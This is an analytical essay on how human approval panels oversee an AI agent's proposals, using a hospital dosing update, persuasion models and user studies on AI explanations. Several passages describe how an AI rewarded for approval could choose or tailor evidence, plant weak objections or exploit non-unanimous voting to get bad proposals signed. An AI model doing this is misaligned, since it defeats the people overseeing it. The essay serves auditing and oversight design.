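Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the three readers of one case, ln(0.110) / ln(0.20) is about 1.4, so the hospital's three signatures give as much protection as 1.4 independent approvers. Two readers of the case count as 1.3 and four as 1.4, so each additional reader adds little. Two readers plus one approver with independent evidence count as 2.3, because an independent approver with the same miss rate adds exactly one.

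The effective number measures overlap, and a panel with less overlap can still miss more. Three independent approvers who each miss 30% have an effective number of 3 and jointly miss 2.7%. A panel with an effective number of 1.4 would jointly miss 1.5% if each member missed 5%. An auditor comparing panels whose members differ in skill should therefore compare their joint miss rates. If members of the same panel have different miss rates, the simplest check on independence is to multiply those rates and see how far the actual joint miss rate exceeds the product.

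Joint misses may be too rare to count reliably, so an auditor might turn to a second formula, which uses only pairs of approvers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of approvers and r is the correlation between two approvers' misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both approvers always miss the same proposals. It equals the share of bad proposals that both miss minus the share they would both miss if independent, all divided by p(1 − p). In the dosing example, r is (0.1265 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.54. With three approvers, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.54), again about 1.4. For a real panel, r has to be measured.

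The two formulas agree here partly by luck, because they measure different things. The second comes from the statistics of averages. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance by n, but the variance falls less when the measurements are correlated. The formula gives the number of independent measurements whose average would be equally precise. A panel in which anyone can veto a proposal does not average opinions, so the formula may estimate its joint misses poorly. With 28 readers of the same case, it gives an effective number of 1.8, while the formula based on joint misses gives 3.0.

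Estimating how many bad proposals get past a whole panel requires data on the whole panel, even when it has only three approvers. If each approver misses 20% of bad proposals and each pair jointly misses 12.6%, all three could jointly miss anywhere from 5.3% to 12.6%, depending on whether the pairs tend to miss the same proposals. The correlation between pairs of approvers is still a useful warning sign.

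### What extra vetoes cost

Every approver who can stop a bad proposal can also stop a good one. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 1,000 updates, 950 good and 50 bad, and each approver signs 90% of the good ones, independently of the others. The table gives the expected results for different panels when every approver must sign.

| Panel | Bad updates approved (of 50) | Good updates approved (of 950) | Share of approved updates that are bad |
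|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10.0 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Two readers of the same case | 6.3 | 770 | 0.8% |
| Three readers of the same case | 5.5 | 693 | 0.8% |
| Four readers of the same case | 4.9 | 623 | 0.8% |
| Two readers of the case, one approver with independent evidence | 1.3 | 693 | 0.2% |
| Three independent approvers | 0.4 | 693 | 0.1% |

After the second reader, each additional reader of the same case refuses about a tenth of the remaining bad updates and about a tenth of the remaining good ones. The panel approves fewer updates, but the chance that an approved update is safe barely changes. This is the limit on confidence from Dietrich and List's model, and a panel of three has reached it.

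Adding a third approver makes the hospital lose about 77 more good updates, whether or not that approver has independent evidence. If the third approver reads the same case as the others, the panel stops fewer than one additional bad update, so the addition is worthwhile only if a bad update does more harm than losing about 90 good ones. With independent evidence, the third approver stops about five additional bad updates, and that threshold falls to about 15 good ones. In practice the hospital may lose fewer good updates, because the AI can often resubmit a refused update with more evidence, so that it is only delayed.

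Approvers may also refuse the same good updates. A clumsy case for a good update could put off all three readers, and if they always refused the same ones, three vetoes would block no more good updates than one. Shared evidence therefore makes a panel less protective but also less likely to block good updates. An organisation that switches its approvers to separate evidence should expect more refusals of good proposals, at least at first, and should not conclude from the increase that the change has failed.

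Three independent approvers block 27.1% of good updates if all three must sign, but only 2.8% if two signatures are enough. Under the two-signature rule, they let through 10.4% of bad updates. Three readers of the same case let through 16.0% under that rule, and 11.0% even when all three must sign. Three independent approvers under the two-signature rule therefore stop slightly more bad updates than three readers of one case who must all sign, and they block about a tenth as many good updates.

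### When the writer chooses the evidence

The calculations so far treat misleading cases as accidents that happen at a fixed rate. But training can reward an AI for winning approval, and an attacker can direct it towards the same goal. Either way, the AI may select evidence for its effect on the approvers.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a writer can gain this way without lying, even when the reader is perfectly rational. In its main example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without further evidence the judge would acquit everyone. The prosecutor chooses the investigation and must report its result honestly.

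If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less precise investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the probability of guilt is 50%, which is enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 defendants, half of them innocent, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

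The prosecutor's investigation gives the judge just enough information to change the verdicts, but it doesn't make them more accurate overall. By acquitting everyone, the judge would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, the judge is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70.

Adding more judges with the same prior belief and the same 50% threshold would not help, because on seeing the same result each would also put the probability of guilt at 50% and convict. In the dosing example, each additional reader caught something because the approvers had separate lapses and hunches. But perfectly rational readers of the same evidence with the same prior belief and threshold always agree, so the effective number of approvers is one.

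A stricter threshold reduces wrongful convictions. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 75%, the prosecutor can get no more than 10 innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones. At 90%, the number falls to about 3. The prosecutor must provide a more precise investigation or lose the convictions. This suggests that one approver who demands strong evidence can provide more protection than a panel of several who apply an ordinary standard.

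Independent information also helps, because the prosecutor's best strategy leaves the judge exactly on the borderline between convicting and acquitting. A small sign of innocence would change the verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little additional information would make the judge better off.

The model assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and cannot hide or distort the result. An AI that writes approval cases may face neither restriction. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender, the party trying to persuade, can gain no more in other communication games, even those that allow free lying. A rational reader who knows that the sender can lie trusts the message less. The prosecutor's 60 convictions are therefore the most that a writer could achieve with rational readers. A persuasive AI might do better with human approvers, who may not be so wary,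 given that quiz participants who relied on persuasive explanations trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones.

### Persuading a group that must agree

*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) extends this approach to a sender who needs every member of a group to approve. The members may have different thresholds and care about different aspects of a project, much as the hospital's three approvers do. If a project is either good for all of them or bad for all of them, the sender provides just enough evidence to satisfy the strictest member, and everyone else approves as well. With the prosecutor's numbers, a panel of judges with thresholds of 50%, 60% and 75% would convict 40 defendants, the same number as the strictest judge would alone.

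The results change when a project can be good in one respect and bad in another. Bardhi and Guo compare a sender who can base every member's evidence on all aspects of the project with one who must give each member evidence about only that member's own aspect. The strictest member does at least as well under the second arrangement, and sometimes better. In groups of at least three, the sender may do best by telling the strictest members the whole truth about their aspects, because their informed approval persuades the others to sign. Either arrangement can be the better one for more lenient members. For the hospital, this is some reason to give the clinical safety lead evidence specifically about dosing safety instead of a general case for release.

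Bardhi and Guo also find a weakness in rules that do not require unanimity. Suppose that approval by either of two members is enough, and the sender can send each a private recommendation. The sender almost always recommends approval to both. It rarely recommends approval to only one, and does so mostly when the project is good for both. A member who receives a recommendation to approve reasons that their vote matters only if the other member has not received one. The project is then probably good, so the member approves, and as a result almost every project passes, whatever its quality.

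Few real approvers reason this way, so the result is best read as a warning about an extreme case. It matters most when an AI can write a different message to each approver and the organisation needs only some of them to agree. When every approver must agree, the sender can't guarantee success, and it makes no difference whether the recommendations are public or private.

In Bardhi and Guo's model, adding another member who must approve never helps the sender. In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) reach a different conclusion because they account for the time and effort it takes to examine evidence. In their model, a sponsor who wants a project approved can give a detailed report to some members and ask the others to sign without reading it. A member who would otherwise refuse may agree once a colleague with similar interests has examined the report and approved. Caillaud and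 Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

Adding a second member with a veto can make approval more likely. Suppose a randomly chosen member is equally likely to be a mild sceptic, who will examine the report and finds the project beneficial 40% of the time, or a firm opponent, who refuses to look at it. A single member approves with probability 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Of two randomly chosen members, at least one is a mild sceptic 75% of the time. If only that member examines the report, and the other trusts their judgement enough to sign when they approve, the project gets both signatures with probability 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%.

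The sponsor benefits when the members have similar interests, because each then has more reason to trust another's approval. An enthusiastic supporter is less useful, because someone who would sign anyway has no reason to examine the report, and the others learn nothing from the signature. This suggests that approval from a known sceptic who has opened the raw record should count for more than approval from the project's champion, and that an auditor should count examinations of the record separately from signatures.

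*Consensus Building* shows that, with two similar members, the sponsor can sometimes do better still by leaving them unsure who has examined the report. The sponsor sometimes asks one of them to investigate and sometimes asks neither, without telling them which. Each signs because the other has probably looked, but occasionally neither has. The same could happen to the hospital's approvers without anyone planning it, if each assumes that a colleague has checked the test results. Caillaud and Tirole find that the sponsor's strategy fails if the members can talk before they vote, because two members who had both been asked to sign without reading the report would tell each other so. A panel can get the same protection by having each approver note which parts of the raw record they opened and share this with the others before they sign.

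## Checking whether people who use the same AI make the same mistakes

Few organisations have recorded enough misses to measure directly how often their approvers miss the same bad proposals. An auditor can start by finding out what each approver relied on, which shows where a single error could have reached several of them.

### Tracing what the approvers share

For a past approval, the auditor answers four questions about each approver:

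1. What did they read about the proposal before deciding?
2. Who or what wrote each item, and from what material?
3. Which AI assistant, if any, answered their questions?
4. Whose verdict had they already seen?

The auditor then marks everything that two or more approvers have in common, including different documents by the same author. Access logs are more reliable than memory for this, since few of the analysts who worked with Claude Code mentioned it when explaining their choices.

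For the dosing update whose tests left out children, the trace is short, because all three approvers read only the agent's two pages. Suppose the hospital responds by giving each approver additional material for the next update. The trace might then look like this:

| | Engineer | Security officer | Clinical safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Two-page case, summary of test results | Two-page case, list of access changes | Two-page case, note on dosing risks |
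| Author | AI agent wrote both | AI agent wrote the case, access system produced the list | AI agent wrote both |
| Assistant consulted | The same AI agent | None | A general assistant, given the case to read |
| Verdicts already seen | None | Engineer's | Engineer's and security officer's |

The approvers now have three different sets of documents, but the agent wrote three of the four documents. The general assistant knew about the update only from the case, so its answers could repeat the same omission. The clinical safety lead also saw two approvals before deciding, both from people who had read the case.

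The access list is the only document the agent didn't write, and it contains nothing about doses. The auditor should therefore repeat the trace for each fact the decision depends on. The security officer has separate evidence about who gained access, but all three approvers still rely on the agent to tell them whether the tests included small children.

A shared item does no harm if it is correct, and approvers who share no items on the list may still have learned the same bad habits. The auditor therefore can't use the trace to determine how often the approvers would miss problems in the same proposals. Some experiments have measured how much the mistakes of people who use the same AI overlap.

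### Trainees who read lung scans with the same AI

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading lung scans. After a lecture and a short workshop, each trainee classified 30 scans as cancerous or benign. Some trainees had help from an AI that marked the suspicious spot and estimated the probability of cancer. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

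The researchers then formed simulated committees of three from the trainees' separate answers and took the majority verdict on each scan. They compared the committees' accuracy with the accuracy expected if the trainees' errors had been independent. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the committees' improvement over a single trainee as a share of the improvement that independent errors would have brought.

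| When trainees had AI help | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 35% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 26% |
| While classifying scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 76% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 79% |
| **Second experiment, last 15 scans** | | | | |
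| Never | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 45% |
| Workshop only, with less information | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% | 39% |
| First 15 scans only | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% | 68% |

All three groups in the second experiment classified the last 15 scans without AI. The trainees who had used it on the first 15 were more accurate than the others, and their errors were more varied. In the workshop, by contrast, AI help made individual trainees more accurate, but their committees fell slightly further below the independent benchmark than committees without AI did.

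He and colleagues suggest that the workshop taught trainees to approach scans the same way, while AI help on live cases let each trainee test their own reading against the AI's. They did not measure the trainees' reasoning, so this explanation is tentative. It still gives an auditor a reason to add a fifth question to the trace, about whether the approvers learned the work from the same AI.

The study also counted how many other trainees in the same group got a scan wrong when one trainee did. The average was 47 without AI, 41 with AI in the workshop and 26 with AI during classification. It fell partly because trainees made fewer errors. If errors had been independent and all scans equally hard, the averages would have been about 27, 24 and 20. Relative to those baselines, AI in the workshop barely reduced the overlap, while AI during classification reduced it a lot.

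Using the same AI therefore doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike. These trainees could always see the scan, and those who used the AI only during classification disagreed with it on 67% of the scans it got wrong and 23% of those it got right. An approver who reads only an AI-written justification has nothing comparable to check it against. Mistakes by the trainees without AI were also far from independent, probably because some scans were hard for everyone.

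Missed cancers matter more for approvals than overall accuracy does, because calling a cancerous scan benign is the closest equivalent to signing a bad proposal. Trainees with AI help only during classification missed 29% of cancers, compared with 21% for trainees without AI. Their committees missed 21.6%, compared with 17.5% for committees without AI, even though the AI had made the trainees' errors more varied and their verdicts more accurate overall, mainly by reducing false alarms. With AI help in both phases, committees missed only 9.1%. An organisation that tests an AI on its approvers should therefore count misses separately from wrongful refusals.

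### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Outside an experiment, people can choose whether to consult an AI and how much weight to give it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that AI had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Three AI models made similar errors on Metaculus questions (the average correlation was 0.77), so heavy reliance on any of them could have made the forecasters' errors more alike.

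The test used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro took the crowd's last forecast before that November and its first after 1 February 2023, then checked whether the crowd had moved towards the AI models' forecast. He found that it had, with a correlation of 0.20. But both the crowd and the models may have been moving towards the truth. If an event looked increasingly likely, for example, forecasters would have raised their estimates even without AI.

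Spiro therefore estimated how far the crowd moved towards the AI forecast after allowing for its movement towards the eventual outcome. For every 10 percentage points between the crowd's earlier forecast and the AI's, the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards the AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 points away from the AI to 0.7 points towards it, so the data are compatible with no influence.

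This is weak evidence that forecasters remained independent. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the site reports a weighted median, which a minority of people copying an AI might not shift. Spiro also generated the AI forecasts in 2025 with models that did not exist in early 2023, so the forecasters could not have consulted them. The result is little evidence about busy approvers who receive an AI-written case with every request.

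An approver may make the same mistakes as the AI without having read its justification. Before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd already tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the AI models did. Across five topics, the correlation between their average errors was 0.87. Five topics are too few to establish a pattern, but Spiro suggests that the models learned biases already present in human writing. To find out how much the justification adds to shared mistakes, an auditor needs to compare approvers who read it with similar approvers who didn't.

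### Several AIs that agree

An approver who doubts one AI might ask two more. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to advice from one, three or five AIs. Their 348 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to see their partner again. They gave an initial answer, read the AIs' predictions and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

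Using three AIs instead of one raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and also improved it on the dating task, but made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Using five AIs did not significantly improve accuracy over one on any task. Whether the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table covers cases in which the participant was right at first and most of the three AIs were wrong.

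| Task | Kept the right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept the right answer when two of three were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

When people saw advice from five AIs, they were less likely to switch to the majority's answer if one AI disagreed with the rest. On reoffending, participants who had disagreed with the majority switched 67% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 38% when one disagreed. The drop was similar for dating, but for income it was too small to rule out chance. When the AIs split three to two, participants were not significantly more accurate after reading the advice.

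Following a unanimous group of AIs is often sensible, because unanimous AIs were more often right in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. But unanimous AIs can also be wrong, and this is more common if they share weaknesses. Suppose three approvers all start with the right answer and respond independently, at the rates seen in the income task. All three would abandon it about 49% of the time if all three AIs opposed them, but only about 6% of the time if one AI took their side. These figures only illustrate what could happen to a panel, because the experiment studied people deciding alone.

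### Three people who follow one agent

The coin-flip experiment with Claude Code also studied analysts working alone, who chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. Suppose three such analysts face the same choice with the same agent, and nothing else links their decisions.

All three would side with the agent about 64% of the time (0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86), compared with 12.5% if each picked between the two options at random. The agent's option would win a majority vote about 95% of the time. All three would choose the other option about 0.3% of the time.

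This is an illustration, since no panel took part in the experiment. The 64% shows how often a manager could receive one agent's preference as a unanimous human judgement. It is not a joint miss rate, because both options were defensible.

Any two of the three would agree 76% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Giving each approver a separate session with the agent would probably not help much, because the agent usually picked the same options even when nobody had assigned it a preference.

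None of these studies randomly assigned whole approval panels to read either one shared AI-written case or separate evidence. An experiment that did this would measure the effect most directly. Every panel would judge the same mix of good and bad proposals under the same procedures and voting rule, and researchers would compare joint miss rates between the two groups. They would also need to record individual miss rates, because separate evidence could make the approvers more independent but leave each of them less well informed.

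### Why managers overcount signatures

A manager who receives three approvals may know that all three people read the same case and still treat their approvals as three separate opinions. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that people often make this mistake. They ran five experiments with 240 participants each. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve, then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that it would.

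One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, a second read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article. Every group also read one pessimistic article. Compared with the group that read one optimistic article, agreement was 15 points higher with four experts and 13 points higher with one expert cited four times. The two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

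The participants had noticed the repetition. They were good at identifying which experts the articles had cited, and the result held among those who identified every source correctly. Four journalists who choose the same expert may each have checked that the expert is reliable, which could justify the participants' reasoning. The second experiment therefore replaced the journalists with students, who were unlikely to have checked anything, and the result was almost the same.

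In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked participants whether several articles are more believable when they cite different sources or the same one. Half chose different sources. Even these participants did not later rate agreement based on different sources significantly differently from agreement based on a single source. Their ratings did differ by six points, though, and with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest tendency to give repeated sources less weight.

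People did much better when the question was whether someone had seen a bear at a school. Four reports that relied on different witnesses raised belief by 23 points over a single report, while four that relied on the same witness raised it by only 4 points. Perhaps people recognize more easily that repeating a sighting adds nothing than that repeating an expert's judgement adds little. If so, a manager might judge approvals more accurately if each one stated what the approver had personally examined, such as "read the test results for children", instead of just recording consent.

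Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied a similar mistake using numbers, so the right answer could be calculated. Participants had to guess how many items were in an imaginary container, using estimates from four computers. In one version, they saw the first computer's estimate directly, and three intermediaries each reported the average of that estimate and one of the other three.

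Their 2013 working paper gives an example in which the four computers estimate 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The participant sees the 12, followed by intermediaries' reports of 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging these four numbers gives about 9.9, because the first computer's estimate also influenced the three reports. The participant can recover the other computers' estimates by doubling each report and subtracting 12. An approver who combines the AI-written case with some knowledge of their own is similar to an intermediary, and a manager who weighs the signatures equally counts the case several times.

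The researchers measured double-counting on a scale from 0 (fully corrected for) to 1 (ignored). According to the study's appendix, the median was 0.68 among 47 people who received the overlapping reports and 0.05 among 47 who saw the four original estimates. Tripling the payment for accurate answers barely changed the result, and participants did not improve over ten rounds. In a simpler version of the task, however, the median fell to 0.

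Enke and Zimmermann also found that drawing people's attention to the overlap had a large effect on their beliefs. Neither they nor Yousif and colleagues studied managers reading approvals, but their results suggest that placing a short trace beside the signatures will help more than telling managers how important a decision is. The trace could show that three people approved and that all of them relied on the agent for the dosing tests.

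Asking a committee to interpret the approvals may not solve the problem either. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas in which small groups, like individuals, often treated correlated evidence as independent.

Sasahara and colleagues point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. They propose checking how often its members disagree. If they disagree less often than independent judges would, after allowing for differences in skill and case difficulty, they may be making the same mistakes.

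This check can easily miss the problem when bad proposals are rare. Of the hospital's 1,000 updates, 50 are bad. Three independent approvers would split on about 24 of the bad updates, while three readers of the same case would split on about 11. But both panels would also split on about 257 good updates, if their members refuse good ones independently. The totals are about 281 and 268, a difference that could easily arise by chance, even though the second panel approves far more bad updates. To detect the overlap, the auditor has to look at the votes on the bad proposals alone.

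## Choosing what the AI-written case should contain

An organisation can change the format of the AI-written case to make approvers less likely to sign a bad proposal. The hospital could have its agent give only a recommendation, such as "approve", or give reasons as well. The agent could instead argue both for and against an update, or present the evidence without making a recommendation. It could also link its claims to the supporting passages in the raw record so that approvers can check them.

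A good format leads approvers to sign when the AI is right and to refuse when it is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide a failure to refuse. If 95% of proposals are good, an approver who signs everything makes the right decision 95% of the time and still approves every bad one.

### Adding reasons to a recommendation

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student passed a course. Every participant saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. All but one group also read the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

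The four groups were about equally accurate, but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only predictions. The increase was smaller for persuasive explanations, where it could have been due to chance, and smaller still for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. An organisation therefore can't count on solving the problem by telling its agent to write neutrally.

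GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so following it more often should have made people more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic decision with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to a seminar summary from UMass Amherst, 72 experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 judgements on 48 entries to a health equity competition. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendations, and some also read its reasons.

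In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and colleagues report that screeners made better decisions with either kind of AI help than without it. Adding reasons made them follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which the reasons also reduced "productive overrides", cases where someone correctly rejects the AI's advice.

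Screeners in this experiment became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned away good entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. This is the opposite of a miss, where an approver accepts a bad proposal. An agent that writes a case for its own proposal argues for approval, so the experiment gives less reason to expect more misses in that setting. The loss of productive overrides is still a warning, because an approver who refuses a bad proposal is overriding the agent.

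These results overstate how well a bare recommendation would work for the hospital. The participants had the table of facts or the competition entry in front of them, so they could form their own view. An approver who receives only the word "approve" must either open the raw record or sign without seeing the evidence.

### Arguments for and against from one AI

If one-sided reasons push people towards the AI's answer, the obvious remedy is to have the AI argue against its answer too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, with people who could rarely check the answer themselves. They showed high school graduates eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer was right.

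| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The AI's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

The acceptance rate for wrong answers is the closest equivalent to a miss rate. One-sided arguments raised it by about four points, and two-sided arguments lowered it by about seven. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. Their figures are slightly more favorable than that conclusion, because one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers more, by about 14 points.

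The study's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% for answers without arguments, 43.9% with one-sided arguments and 40.9% with two-sided ones. One-sided arguments look better than none by this measure, even though people who read them accepted more wrong answers. This is because false trust falls whenever people accept enough additional right answers. For an auditor who wants to know how many bad proposals get through, the acceptance rate for wrong answers is a better measure.

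The experiment was too small to settle the matter. With 25 people in each group, each format had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the margin of error on the difference between two formats is roughly 14 points. Participants found one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, compared with 72% for two-sided arguments. A hospital that asked its approvers which format they preferred might well choose the one that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

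In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with 192 people who answered difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a language model that was right on three of their four questions, and then answered again. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation.

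Those who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, although this comparison was exploratory. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. Their stated probabilities were further from the truth on average, probably because deferring confidently to the AI works well when it is usually right. An organisation that judged the two-argument format by average performance could reject it even though it helps with the rare bad proposal.

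When one AI writes both sides, it also decides how strong each side will be. An agent rewarded for approvals could fill the case against release with minor objections that are easy to answer, which might reassure approvers more than seeing no objections. A second AI instructed to oppose the proposal would have less reason to do this.

### Leaving out the recommendation

The largest benefit appeared in an experiment where the AI presented both sides and made no recommendation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied 450 people who reported illegal posts on a mock social network. For each post, participants chose the provision of German law that it violated. A third had no AI help. A third used a conventional assistant, which highlighted one provision and gave a short rationale. The rest used what the researchers call evaluative AI, which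 listed arguments for and against several provisions without highlighting any.

Each participant with AI help saw one illegal post for which the assistant was right and another for which it was wrong. When it was wrong, 74.0% of people with the evaluative version chose the correct provision, compared with 46.0% of those with the conventional one. When it was right, 82.0% chose correctly with the evaluative version and 86.7% with the conventional one. That smaller difference could be due to chance, but it could also be a real loss of accuracy.

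When the evaluative assistant was wrong, the researchers had it present stronger supporting arguments for the wrong provision than for its competitors. People still did much better with it than with the conventional assistant. The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision was close in meaning to the right one, and smaller when the wrong provision was irrelevant, an error that users of the conventional assistant often caught anyway. This is encouraging for approvals, where plausible errors are the dangerous ones.

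If the same rates applied to one hospital approver deciding on 950 good updates and 50 bad ones, switching from the conventional format to the evaluative one would stop 14 more bad updates and block about 45 more good ones. The switch would be worthwhile if a bad release did more than about three times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Decisions would also take longer. When the assistant was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with the evaluative format and 204 with the conventional one.

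Choosing among several provisions differs from deciding whether to sign, so these rates are only a rough guide. Sekwenz and colleagues also removed the highlighted answer, gave arguments for several provisions instead of a rationale for one, and added opposing arguments all at once, so the results don't show which change helped most. Although decisions improved, trained coders rated the participants' written explanations about equally in all three groups, so an auditor who reads only the reasons on an approval form could miss the improvement.

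A hospital can't fully reproduce this format, because an agent that submits an update for approval has already shown that it favours release. Recchia and colleagues warn that an AI's view may bias people even when they have only guessed it. Deleting "Recommendation: approve" should still help if it stops the case from being organised around a conclusion, but it helps less if every remaining sentence supports release.

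### The LSAT experiment, where explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a clear benefit from one-sided explanations. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group of 20 saw only the answers, and three other groups of 20 each saw the answers with a different addition.

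| What participants saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read AI-written explanations got the best results whether the AI was right or wrong, and they were the only group more accurate than the AI itself. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that explanations only persuade.

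The groups were small, but the advantage in overall accuracy was large and statistically significant. The advantage in correcting errors is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for both measures, which suggests a copying mistake. Even with the AI's explanation, people failed to correct more than half of its errors. Some people may have rejected the AI's wrong answer and then picked another wrong one. That would count as a failure on the LSAT, but an approver only has to refuse.

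In the same paper, explanations did not help with visual puzzles that asked people to find the missing panel of a pattern. Among 100 students, those who saw the AI's answer with an AI-written explanation corrected 16.2% of its errors, while those who saw the answer with probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences between formats fell just short of statistical significance. In a separate experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Reading the explanation then made the students more confident but not more accurate (48.8%).

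### Can the reader check the reasons?

These results may be mixed because a rationale helps when the reader can check its steps from the page, and hurts when checking needs facts that the page leaves out. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so if the AI says that a conclusion follows from the second sentence, the reader can look at that sentence. A table of facts about a student does not settle whether the student passed, so the reader cannot check a plausible story about study time and absences against the outcome. Such stories increased reliance without improving accuracy.

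The visual puzzles fit this explanation less well, because they also had all the necessary information on the page. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating a verbal explanation back into shapes may take a lot of effort. If so, checking the explanation could be as hard as solving the puzzle. Palod and colleagues' exam problems were also complete, but the researchers chose participants who knew enough to engage with an explanation and not enough to verify the answer on their own.

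Reasons therefore help if they make checking the answer easier for the particular reader than working it out alone. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who similarly concluded that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make advice easier to verify.

Palod and colleagues' results offer a partial test, because they asked participants how well they knew each problem. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given time, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone and 61% with one-sided arguments. Among people who could not solve it, the arguments raised accuracy only from 47% to 51%. People who already knew the answer did slightly worse with the arguments. This pattern would be expected if arguments mainly help readers who can check them but have not yet worked out the answer. But summaries of the AI's reasoning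 helped people who could not solve the problem more than those who thought they could with time.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts deferred to an AI's skin cancer diagnoses even when the diagnoses were wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors.

None of these experiments varied how easily people could check an explanation while keeping the task, the AI and the readers the same. Cohen and colleagues say they can't isolate why their two tasks gave different results, because the tasks also used different AI models. Checkability is a reasonable basis for designing a case, but an organisation should test whether it helps its own approvers.

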